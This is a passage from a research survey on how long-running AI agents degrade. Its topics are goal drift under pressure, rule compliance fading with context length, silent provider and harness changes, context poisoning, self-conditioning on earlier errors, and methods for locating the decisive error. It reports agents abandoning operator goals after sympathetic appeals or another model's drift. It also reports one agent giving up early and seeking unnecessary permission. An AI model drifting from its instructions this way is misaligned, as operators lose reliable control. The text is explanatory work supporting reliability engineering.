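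An agent's compliance appears to depend on what is in its context as well as on how long the context is. In a second set of sessions, Gamage added definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools that the agent didn't need, about 10,000 tokens in all. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 was 60% without these tools and 10% with them. For two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage also tried filler definitions of similar length without the cloud-related content. The filler reduced Gemini's compliance much less than the cloud tools did, and it didn't reduce Llama's.

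It is unknown whether rules weaken in the same way when breaking them has real consequences. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never reveal a password", but did not test the password rule. Developers may well train models to protect passwords but have little reason to train them to avoid bullet points.

Agents in production can also run far longer than any of these tests. The longest trading runs reached about 140,000 tokens. Menon and colleagues cite evidence that even capable models can fail catastrophically over more than 20 million tokens, from Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which an agent manages a vending machine. An agent that stays on course in the trading simulation may therefore still drift in a job that lasts a hundred times longer.

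### Competing demands

Agents sometimes stray from their goals after a request that seems reasonable. While designing their emails, Arike and colleagues noticed that appeals to be helpful, for example to a pension fund with retirees to pay, worked better than blunt demands to abandon the goal. They suggest that training models to be helpful, harmless and honest contributes to this, because it makes such appeals somewhat persuasive even when the instructions rule out acting on them.

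A model might also rank the user's wishes above its original instructions. Menon and colleagues tested this with a user message that directly contradicted the assigned goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the original goal in every run, while both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. But a model's result on this test predicted its drift poorly. Qwen3-235B ranked third, behind the two GPT models, yet it readily adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. A company therefore can't assume that a model that obeys its instructions in a direct conflict will keep to them through a long run.

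A drift score is also useful only if the agent's instructions are sound, because it measures obedience to them and not whether a departure was bad. In the simulated emergency room, the agent is told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition, and is pressured to treat the sickest first. An agent that gives in gets a worse score, though many people would prefer its behaviour.

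### Remedies and their costs

The best-tested remedy is to state the goal more explicitly. This worked well against pressure in models from 2024, but it did not prevent drift after a goal switch. In the takeover runs, Menon and colleagues added a sentence saying that the budget included existing investments. GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistent recovery, while the other models improved slightly or not at all. The main drawback is reduced flexibility, since an agent told to ignore everything but profit cannot make legitimate exceptions.

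Gamage writes that repeating the rules during the run restores compliance, but doesn't report testing this. The proposed schedule also looks too lax. Gamage would repeat the rules before compliance falls to 50%, which happens at about turn 11 for Mistral Large 3 and turn 7 for Qwen 3.5. By then nearly half the reports may already break the rule, and with the extra tools loaded, Qwen was far below 50% by turn 5. Each repetition also adds to the context, where the model can still copy the earlier violations.

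A fresh session would remove those violations. Gamage proposes resetting Mistral's context at around 15,000 tokens, but this proposal, too, was not tested. Indirect evidence suggests a reset could help. Models answered better from Chroma's short prompts, and drift fell when Arike and colleagues removed the record of earlier trading. However, Chroma's short prompts came from a dataset in which people had already marked the relevant passages. A harness has no such marks, so it may leave out something the agent needs. A reset also doesn't change external state. A trading agent with a clean context would still own the wrong stocks, and failing to sell them was a common form of drift in both trading studies.

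Using a better model or more reasoning helps, but not consistently. A stronger model may still drift if it takes over from one that has already drifted, so using it from the start is probably safer, though more expensive. Reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopt a reversed goal, but in the emergency room scenario the reasoning version was one of only two newer models that drifted under ordinary pressure. Reasoning also uses more tokens and time at each step. None of these studies measured the expense or delay its remedies would add.

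Software can check whether an agent has followed some rules. Gamage detected every violation by searching the text for forbidden or missing strings, and a harness could run the same search before releasing a response. But each rule needs its own check, which someone has to write and maintain. All of Mistral's reports contained the incident number, so a monitor that looked only for that would have raised no alarm. A string search also can't check whether an agent has met a goal such as "resolve the customer's problem".

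## Changes in behaviour across weeks and software versions

A new session removes the drift that built up in the previous one, but the agent may still behave differently than it did a month earlier. Suppose the shop's agent handles 90% of its tasks correctly in March and 85% in April, although nobody at the shop has edited its rules, tools or settings. The provider may have changed the model or the software that runs it. The harness or a tool may have changed, or customers may be making harder requests. It is also possible that nothing changed and the drop is due to chance.

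### What can change without the operator

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early demonstration that a model can change while keeping its name. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because it had become less likely to reason step by step when asked to, so a prompt that worked in March could stop working in June.

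The same weights can also produce different output on different chips or serving software. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends a model 800 short requests every few hours and runs a statistical test for changes in the replies. The monitor tracked one model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, at several hosting companies. In November 2025, the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's service raised an alarm. When the monitor flagged a change at a third host, Parasail, in December, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Three of the paper's four authors work for the organisation behind the monitor, and an alarm shows only that the output has changed, which may not make an agent any worse.

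In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested 189 endpoints, the addresses customers send queries to, every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. They found 9 likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks and 11 across 71 at the provider Chutes. Their method doesn't show whether a change came from new model weights or new graphics cards.

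Changes to the harness can be small and frequent. Anthropic's release notes for its coding agent, Claude Code, list a change to the typefaces the agent should treat as good defaults. The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, can also change. Chauvin and colleagues count three occasions in 2025 when users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed one on a bad update and the other two on rogue employees.

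A tool's schema, the description of the arguments it accepts, can change. If the shop's payment company starts reading amounts in cents instead of dollars, a call to refund 54.04 might return an error or pay the customer 54 cents, even though the model made the same call as the day before.

Finally, the tasks can change. Suppose the shop's agent succeeds on 95% of simple returns and 70% of disputes. If disputes grow from 20% to 40% of its work, its overall success rate falls from 90% to 85% even though the agent hasn't changed. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%, based on what freelancers charge for similar work. More valuable tasks aren't necessarily harder, but a company comparing success rates across those months would need to check whether its tasks had become harder.

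*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found in tests across many sessions that accumulated memories can also change an agent's behaviour, even when its weights are frozen.

### Identical runs that end differently

An agent can succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next even if its model and software haven't changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three models with two harnesses and ran each combination ten times on the same 500 coding tasks, at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Success rates in the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

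The variation remained at temperature zero, where the model should always pick its most probable token. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way a server batches requests can change which token is most probable. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and because an agent rereads its own output, these small differences led to different solutions.

A measure called pass^k captures this kind of inconsistency. Yao and colleagues introduced it as the chance that all $k$ attempts at one task succeed, averaged across tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

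$$\text{pass}^k = p^k, \qquad 0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

An agent that gets a return right nine times in ten will get it right eight times in a row only 43% of the time. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from $n$ attempts at a task, $c$ of them successful, as the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no failure, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 9 successes in 10 attempts and $k = 2$, this gives 36/45, or 0.8.

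An agent with an average success rate of 90% across many tasks can have a pass^8 above 43%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. More generally, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is at least $p^k$ when attempts share a hidden condition that affects their success. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) quotes GPT-4o's results in the mock shop as 61% on one attempt and 25% on all eight. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so many of the failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. An operator can look for the cause of a failure that recurs on the same task, but rewriting a rule may do little about failures scattered at random.

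### How many tasks a comparison needs

To tell a real fall from bad luck, the shop needs far more tasks than most people would guess. Suppose it wants to detect a fall from $p_1 = 0.90$ to $p_2 = 0.85$. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall of this size (the power). The standard approximation for the number of tasks in each period is

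$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.2175}{0.0025} \approx 680.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the change is squared in the denominator, small changes take many more tasks to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% would take about 3,800 tasks in each period. With only 50 tasks in each, the shop would notice the fall to 85% about one time in eight.

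Running the same tasks in both periods can reduce the number of tasks needed. McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to compare settings, counts only the tasks whose outcome changed. If 9% of tasks went from success to failure and 4% went the other way, about 400 tasks would be enough to detect the difference. The calculation for live tasks also assumes that they are independent. Fifty refunds that fail during one outage at the payment company are not independent, so they should be treated as closer to one failure than to fifty.

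### What providers found in their own systems

Providers can compare complaints with their own release records, so their postmortems are the best field evidence on this kind of change. Anthropic has published two. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the software and hardware that serve its models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to the harness.

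| Fault | In effect | Why tests missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long contexts | 5 August to 4 September 2025, longer on some platforms | Quality tests did not run continuously on live systems |
| A speed optimisation produced stray characters, such as Thai in English answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | No release test looked for unexpected characters |
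| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable token | Late August to 4 September 2025 for Haiku 3.5, to 12 September for Opus 3 | It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort dropped from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most command-line sessions |
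| New instructions limited the length of messages | 16 to 20 April 2026 | The first set of tests showed no loss |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

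The compiler bug had been present for months, but a workaround that Anthropic's engineers added in December 2024 for a related fault happened to hide it. They removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations in 2025. Its models often recover from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss a decline in quality. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

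The reasoning bug of 2026 is the closest of the six to a memory failure. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the context, so that the model can see why it made each edit. To save users money, Anthropic's engineers meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to an idle session, but the harness cleared it at every turn from then on. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests.

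The new instructions told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in its final response. Several weeks of testing revealed no problem. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Detecting a drop of that size, such as from 90% to 87%, takes nearly 1,800 tasks for each version, according to the formula above.

Anthropic deliberately reduced the default effort, trading quality for speed. Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson told users the change was in the changelog. Claude Code also displayed a notice, but most users kept the new default. A company whose agent ran on the default settings could have missed both the changelog entry and the notice, and seen only that its agent had become worse.

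Outsiders can't fully check these accounts, and one user's measurements only partly match Anthropic's. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. TechRadar reported that cases of the agent giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to around ten a day. That timing fits the lower default effort, but Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before the first change Anthropic lists. Either Anthropic's account is incomplete or the analysis picked up something else, such as a change in her team's work. According to dev.ua, Claude generated the published report, which is another reason for caution.

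*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a dedicated OpenAI team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one after users complained that Codex had got worse. The team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in token selection that made answers switch language mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more tools and running more sessions long enough to need compaction, and OpenAI's tests showed that performance fell with each compaction. Part of the decline may therefore have come from how people were using the agent.

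*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user named johnzfitch, describes a regression that OpenAI's search missed and traces it to a security step that ran whenever Codex started. By this account, the fault shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and went unreported until January 2026.

### The "73 interactions" figure

The postmortems describe sudden changes with a cause that someone could find and reverse. Rath (2026) claims in *Agent Drift* that groups of agents degrade gradually as they keep working, even if nobody changes the software. The paper's best-known number, a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, comes from a simulation rather than from deployed agents.

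Rath simulated 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance, "modelled" on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. The first 20 interactions of each workflow serve as its baseline. An Agent Stability Index then scores later behaviour in rolling windows of 50 interactions:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,C + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,B$$

Each letter is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability.

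- $C$, response consistency, covers the similarity of outputs, the similarity of reasoning, and how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy.
- $T$, tool use, covers which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments.
- $I$, coordination, covers how often agents agree, how many messages a handover takes, and whether each agent keeps to its role.
- $B$, behavioural boundaries, covers the length of replies, new kinds of error, and how often a person has to intervene.

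Rath doesn't explain how the simulated agents' behaviour changes from one interaction to the next, so readers can't tell whether drift emerged from the simulation or was one of its assumptions. Rath promises to release the code on publication and the data on request, but the paper came with neither.

The definition of drift also changes within the paper. The methods section requires an index below 0.75 for three windows in a row, but the median of 73 interactions is based on a looser threshold of 0.85. In the paper's figures, the index starts at about 0.94 and falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions early on. At that rate, it would reach 0.85 after about 56 interactions and 0.75 after about 120. If the windows begin after the baseline, the first one ends at interaction 70, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a quarter of the simulated workflows had drifted by interaction 52.

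Rath reports a success rate of 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones, which also needed human intervention about three times as often. The comparison of intervention rates is partly circular, because the intervention rate is one of the twelve measures used to decide whether a system has drifted. The three proposed remedies (summarising old history, routing work away from unstable agents and adding examples from the baseline period) have been tried only in the same simulation.

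A useful idea in the index is to monitor what an agent does as well as whether it succeeds. The shop could track how often its agent looks up the order before a refund, and investigate any sudden fall. But a single score doesn't show which measure changed, and it counts any departure from the baseline as bad, so an agent could score as less stable because it began asking for confirmation more reliably.

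### Pinned versions, fixed tests and staged releases

Pinning means requesting a specific version of a model instead of the latest one. It protects against the kind of change that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured. It would not have prevented any of Anthropic's six faults, because none involved new weights. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 still received the length limits that Anthropic shipped alongside Opus 4.7.

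Customers also can't see whether a provider keeps a pinned version unchanged, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. Their hourly check for changes would cost about $0.14 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeated runs of a small algebra test. But it needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter gateway return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text and was tried on 131 endpoints.

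An operator can also pin the harness and tools, but this delays fixes as well as new faults. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in a numbered release, so an operator who had pinned the previous release would have kept the bug.

A fixed test set removes the effect of a changing workload, but it can detect only failures that its tasks provoke. A test made of short conversations would never have triggered the reasoning bug. The problems in public test sets can also end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped using a popular coding benchmark because it was increasingly contaminated in this way. A new model could then score higher because it was familiar with the problems, which would hide a real decline. The shop can avoid this by writing private tests from its own past cases, but it has to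 update them as its customers' requests change, and after each update the scores can't be compared with those from earlier months.

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users first. Both versions then receive the same mix of tasks, whereas the mix may differ between March and April. But if the shop handles 1,000 tasks a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, it needs about eight days to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. Anthropic released changes to small groups first in 2025, but this didn't catch the three serving faults. Since April 2026 it has promised longer trial periods and more gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce quality.

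A staged release also tests only the changes an operator makes. If the provider alters the model for everyone at once, both groups of the shop's customers get the altered model, so comparing them doesn't reveal the change.

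## False information that later steps build on

An agent can write a false statement that later misleads it. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the order for the water bottle, misreads the payment record and notes in its recap that the customer paid by gift card. The recap stays in the context, and a few steps later the agent reads it, proposes a refund to the gift card, gets hasty approval and sends the money there. Every step after the recap would be sensible if the recap were true.

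This is context poisoning that starts with the agent's own mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls the general pattern "history error accumulation" and lists other things that can carry a mistake forward, such as a half-built table, a partial code edit or a plan based on a wrong diagnosis. The final output can be consistent and still wrong. As runs get longer, agents also tend to patch the latest problem instead of rechecking the assumption behind it. The agent's ordinary messages are enough to cause this failure, though a summary can also add an invented rule, and a saved note can take a false claim into later sessions.

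### The guard who wanted tea

The best-documented case is in Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue through a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way, and the player has to buy him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini repeatedly treated the Tea as necessary and spent many hours looking for it.

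The false belief came from the model's weights, but the harness helps explain why it lasted. The context contained a list of goals and a summary of past actions, which the harness renewed every 100 turns and compressed again every 1,000. A false belief could be in both the goals and the summary, so correcting one would leave the other wrong. The report calls this context poisoning and says it can take a very long time to undo. Poisoned runs produced some odd plans, such as walking into a house and out again because that might make the guard move.

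As a safeguard, the harness also had a second instance of Gemini criticise the first one's play every 25 turns and try to point out hallucinations. But the second instance saw only the same poisoned context, so it had little reason to disagree with it. The report names this second instance as one of the causes of these fixations.

In a second run, the prompt told the model to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. The report says that this avoided several hallucinations but may have kept the model from using helpful knowledge. It doesn't state how often poisoning occurred, and one run is weak evidence that the new prompt works.

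### What 99% per step adds up to

Small error rates matter a great deal in long runs. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability $p$, and any error ruins the run, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. At 99% per step,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the number of steps $H$ an agent can complete with probability $s$:

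$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, or 693 steps if its accuracy is 99.9%. That gain of less than one percentage point might look trivial on a test of short tasks, but it lets the agent complete ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and neither holds for real agents.

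The estimate is too pessimistic because agents can recover from errors. If the agent repairs half its errors before they do any harm, only 0.5% of steps cause a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 61%. That repair rate is plausible. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 57% of later errors. The figure was 76% when the later error was of the same type and 48% when it was of a different type. The study concludes that experience of recovery helps, but some types of error may be easier to fix, which would produce the same gap.

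The estimate is too optimistic if the error rate rises during the run. If the rate climbs steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the hundredth, the chance of an error-free run falls to 13%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a linear increase like this and reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely.

Repeated errors don't lower the 37% chance of a flawless run, because a run stops being flawless at the first error. They matter when the agent could have recovered from one mistake but not ten. Suppose 1,000 runs of 100 steps contain 1,000 errors, so that accuracy is 99% per step. If the errors fall at random, about 370 runs have no errors. If they come in groups of ten, one group per run, 900 runs have no errors and the other 100 have ten each, too many to recover from. An operator therefore can't calculate a success rate from average step accuracy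 without knowing how the errors cluster.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes lead to more mistakes, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in the test, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

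A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier mistakes weren't counted again. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on, either because the context was getting longer or because it contained more wrong answers.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with fabricated ones, set the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. Size largely solved the problem of length, at least over 100 turns. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell in the largest models too. The researchers call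 this effect self-conditioning. It closely resembles the copying of earlier trades in the hedge-fund simulation, and they offer a similar explanation.

Reasoning models did far better. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning trains thinking models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. Another possible reason is that reasoning from earlier turns is removed from the context, so the model considers each turn afresh.

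This result is narrower than the paper's claim that "thinking fixes self-conditioning". The scoring gives full marks to a model that adds correctly to a wrong total, even though the total stays wrong. A reasoning model might likewise do the arithmetic for a partial refund correctly but use an order value it misread ten steps earlier. In the trading simulation, some thinking models only partly recovered from another model's drift.

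Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies for models that don't reason. Prompting the model to recheck its total at every turn helped Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better. This suits the task because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but a shop's agent that kept only its last few turns might forget which customer it had identified.

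The task is artificial, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resemble self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because they are based on annotations that mention an agent repeating its earlier mistakes, and an agent may also repeat itself because it can't do the task.

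The effect appears not to have been directly replicated so far, though later work tests its limits. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used a simpler task, adding one to a written counter, and the counter stayed correct. The paper argues that the two results are compatible because the running-total task requires a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn. Self-conditioning may therefore depend on how hard each step is. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It attributes the repetition to the wording of the failed call in the context, not to the error message that follows it.

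### Correcting the record while the world is still wrong

In the running-total task, deleting a wrong answer removes the error completely. But if an agent refunds the wrong card, the money stays on that card even after the harness deletes every message about the refund.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used a benchmark in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by querying tools. They saved the state at 319 points where an agent had just entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from exact copies. They measured the share of the next few squares, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct.

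| What the context contained | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original record, with the error visible | 50% |
| The original record and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original record and a note that named the error and gave the right value | 66% |
| An edited record in which the agent seemed to have entered the right value | 44% |

The last version did the worst, although it looks the cleanest. It contained the right value but also described the square as finished when the grid still held the wrong entry.

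A second experiment, on simulated apps with databases, varied whether a write had taken effect and whether its receipt reported success or failure. Agents completed more tasks when the receipt was accurate. If the write had not taken effect, they completed 28% of tasks with a receipt that reported success and 45% with one that reported failure. If it had taken effect, they completed 49% with a success receipt and 38% with a failure receipt.

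Writing the note that helped required the right answer, which a harness in production often doesn't have. A note that only flagged the error, without giving a replacement value, had no clear effect. The team also made the records false on purpose, so the experiments don't show how often false records occur, but their source data give some idea. Agents declared 1,074 of the grid tasks finished, and in 393 of these the grid held a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as set. The confirmations accurately reported what had been entered but didn't show whether it was right.

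A harness that removes mistakes from the context to prevent self-conditioning should therefore repair the external state first, or at least leave a record that it still needs repair.

### How AgentRx looks for the decisive error

After a failed run, someone has to work out which step to fix. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-step automated method that looks for the first failure from which the agent never recovers.

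1. Software converts the logs of different agent systems into a common format.
2. A language model reads the tools' schemas and any written policy, and turns them into constraints that apply to every run.
3. At each step, the model adds constraints that apply only to this run, based on the task and on what has happened so far. In one example, an agent looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirt options, so the new constraint recounts the options in the tool's response.
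4. Each constraint has a condition that determines when it applies. Where it does, code checks the constraint if the data are structured, and a language model checks it if the question is one of meaning.
5. The system logs every violation with the evidence for it.
6. A judge, which is also a language model, reads the trace, the log and a checklist of yes-or-no questions. It names the decisive step and assigns one of nine categories, such as misreading a tool's output or inventing information. It may overrule the log, because some violations are harmless.

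In the refund example, step 3 might produce the constraint that the payment method in the recap must match the order record. The log would then show the error in the recap, well before the refund.

To test the method, three annotators labelled failed runs by hand, taking 20 to 24 minutes per run. The resulting benchmark has 170 runs. Of these, 39 are GPT-4o runs in the mock shop of Yao and colleagues, and 42 come from Flash, which diagnoses incidents in live cloud services. Another 44 come from Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, and the remaining 45 come from earlier collections. The table gives the share of runs in which each version named exactly the step the annotators had chosen.

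| Source of runs | Judge alone | Judge with log and checklist | Best of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock shop | 30% | 39% | 43% |
| Flash | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Magentic-One | 33% | 36% | 36% |
| Earlier collections | 52% | 61% | 61% |

The paper's main result is a 75% average improvement over prior work. This is a relative gain over an adapted version of an earlier method, which found the right step in only 19% of the mock-shop runs. Compared with a judge that only reads the trace, the log and checklist add between zero and about ten percentage points. The main results also use the best setting for each source, which a user would not know in advance. For Flash, the best setting used the checklist without the log. Flash runs also have a median of only three steps, so there are few wrong steps to choose.

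Even so, the nine-point gain on the mock shop is useful, and an engineer can check the log. A cheaper version that writes all its constraints at once costs about $0.18 per trace, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

One of AgentRx's mistakes shows why the task is difficult. In a Magentic-One run, the orchestrator, which directs the other agents, based its plan on the false assumption that a PDF had downloaded. AgentRx attributed the failure to a content filter that did block the run, but only at step 51, long after the run had gone wrong.

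### Who&When and the methods that followed

The earlier method comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from Magentic-One. For each run, human annotators identified one responsible agent and one decisive step.

In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to find the step containing the decisive error with a system called AgentScope. It turns each step of the raw trace into a structured record of its purpose, reasoning and action, along with signals such as missing information. It then runs a separate check for each of ten failure types. One check tests whether the action matches the purpose of the previous step. A model then picks the decisive error from the candidates these checks produce. AgentScope's accuracy ranged from 25% to 78% on the automatically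 assembled teams, but only from 22% to 34% on the longer Magentic-One runs.

Bi and colleagues built a second dataset by injecting errors into runs that had succeeded. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but the injected errors may not resemble the ones agents make by themselves. Accuracy on this dataset was between 28% and 54%.

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors lead to other errors, instead of looking for a single decisive one. It uses traces in which annotators have marked several errors, and counts how often one type comes before another and makes it more likely. For the most promising pairs, a language model repairs the earlier error and continues the run, to test whether the later error disappears. The result is a graph of which errors tend to lead to which. A judge uses the graph to list the errors in a new trace, then searches again for the errors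 that usually follow from them.

With GPT-oss-120B as the judge, the graph raised the score for identifying error types in GAIA runs from 26 to 37 out of 100. The score for getting both the type and the location right rose only from 5 to 9, and on coding runs it stayed at zero. Hou and colleagues built each graph from all the annotated traces, including the runs they tested it on, so it reflects general patterns in those runs, although it contains no labels for individual runs. They also kept every tool output unchanged when they repaired an error, even though a repaired refund call, for example, would return a different receipt. The test therefore misses errors that spread through tools.

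In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs in full, 88 of them from Who&When, and trace each failure to its earliest fault. The five projects look for different things, so their accuracy figures can't be used to rank them.

| Work | What it tries to find |
|---|---|
| Who&When | The step whose correction would have prevented the failure |
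| Barke and colleagues | The first failure from which the agent never recovers |
| Bi and colleagues | The failure whose later effects best explain the result |
| Hou and colleagues | Every error, and the usual links between types of error |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | The earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure |

### Why people disagree about the decisive step

People who share a definition can agree well. Barke and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs that three annotators labelled independently. They take this as evidence that their categories are clear, but clear categories are not quite the same as agreement on the step.

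Disagreement about where a failure began grows when the definitions differ. In one Magentic-One run, the Who&When label marks an error that the orchestrator later repaired by handing the job to another agent. Barke and colleagues chose a later step, where an agent invented a file path, because the run never recovered from that error. Across the 88 Who&When runs, Claude placed the origin at the human-labelled step in 40, at an earlier step in 37 and at a later step in 11. No human checked a sample of Claude's labels for agreement, so some differences may be Claude's mistakes. When Claude chose an earlier step, however, the origin was often a false assumption in the plan, and the human label marked the step that acted on it.

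The Who&When definition also requires annotators to judge whether the agent would have succeeded if one step had been right, and usually nobody reruns the agent to check. If two independent faults would each have ruined the run, no step meets the definition, because correcting either one alone wouldn't have saved the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded a second independent fault in 26 of their 95 runs.

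In other cases, the last fault lies outside the agents. A text search of the Who&When logs showed that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark has no label for this kind of failure. In 21 of those 25 runs, it labels an agent other than the orchestrator as responsible, although the orchestrator's request triggered the filter.

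The visible error may appear long after its cause because a false belief does no damage until a step depends on it. In the Who&When runs, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through. The median distance from the fault to the visible failure was 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126. The median was 8.5 steps for misread tool results and 5 for invented facts. In the refund case, only the payment to the gift card looks wrong, but adding a rule about gift cards would not fix the earlier misreading.

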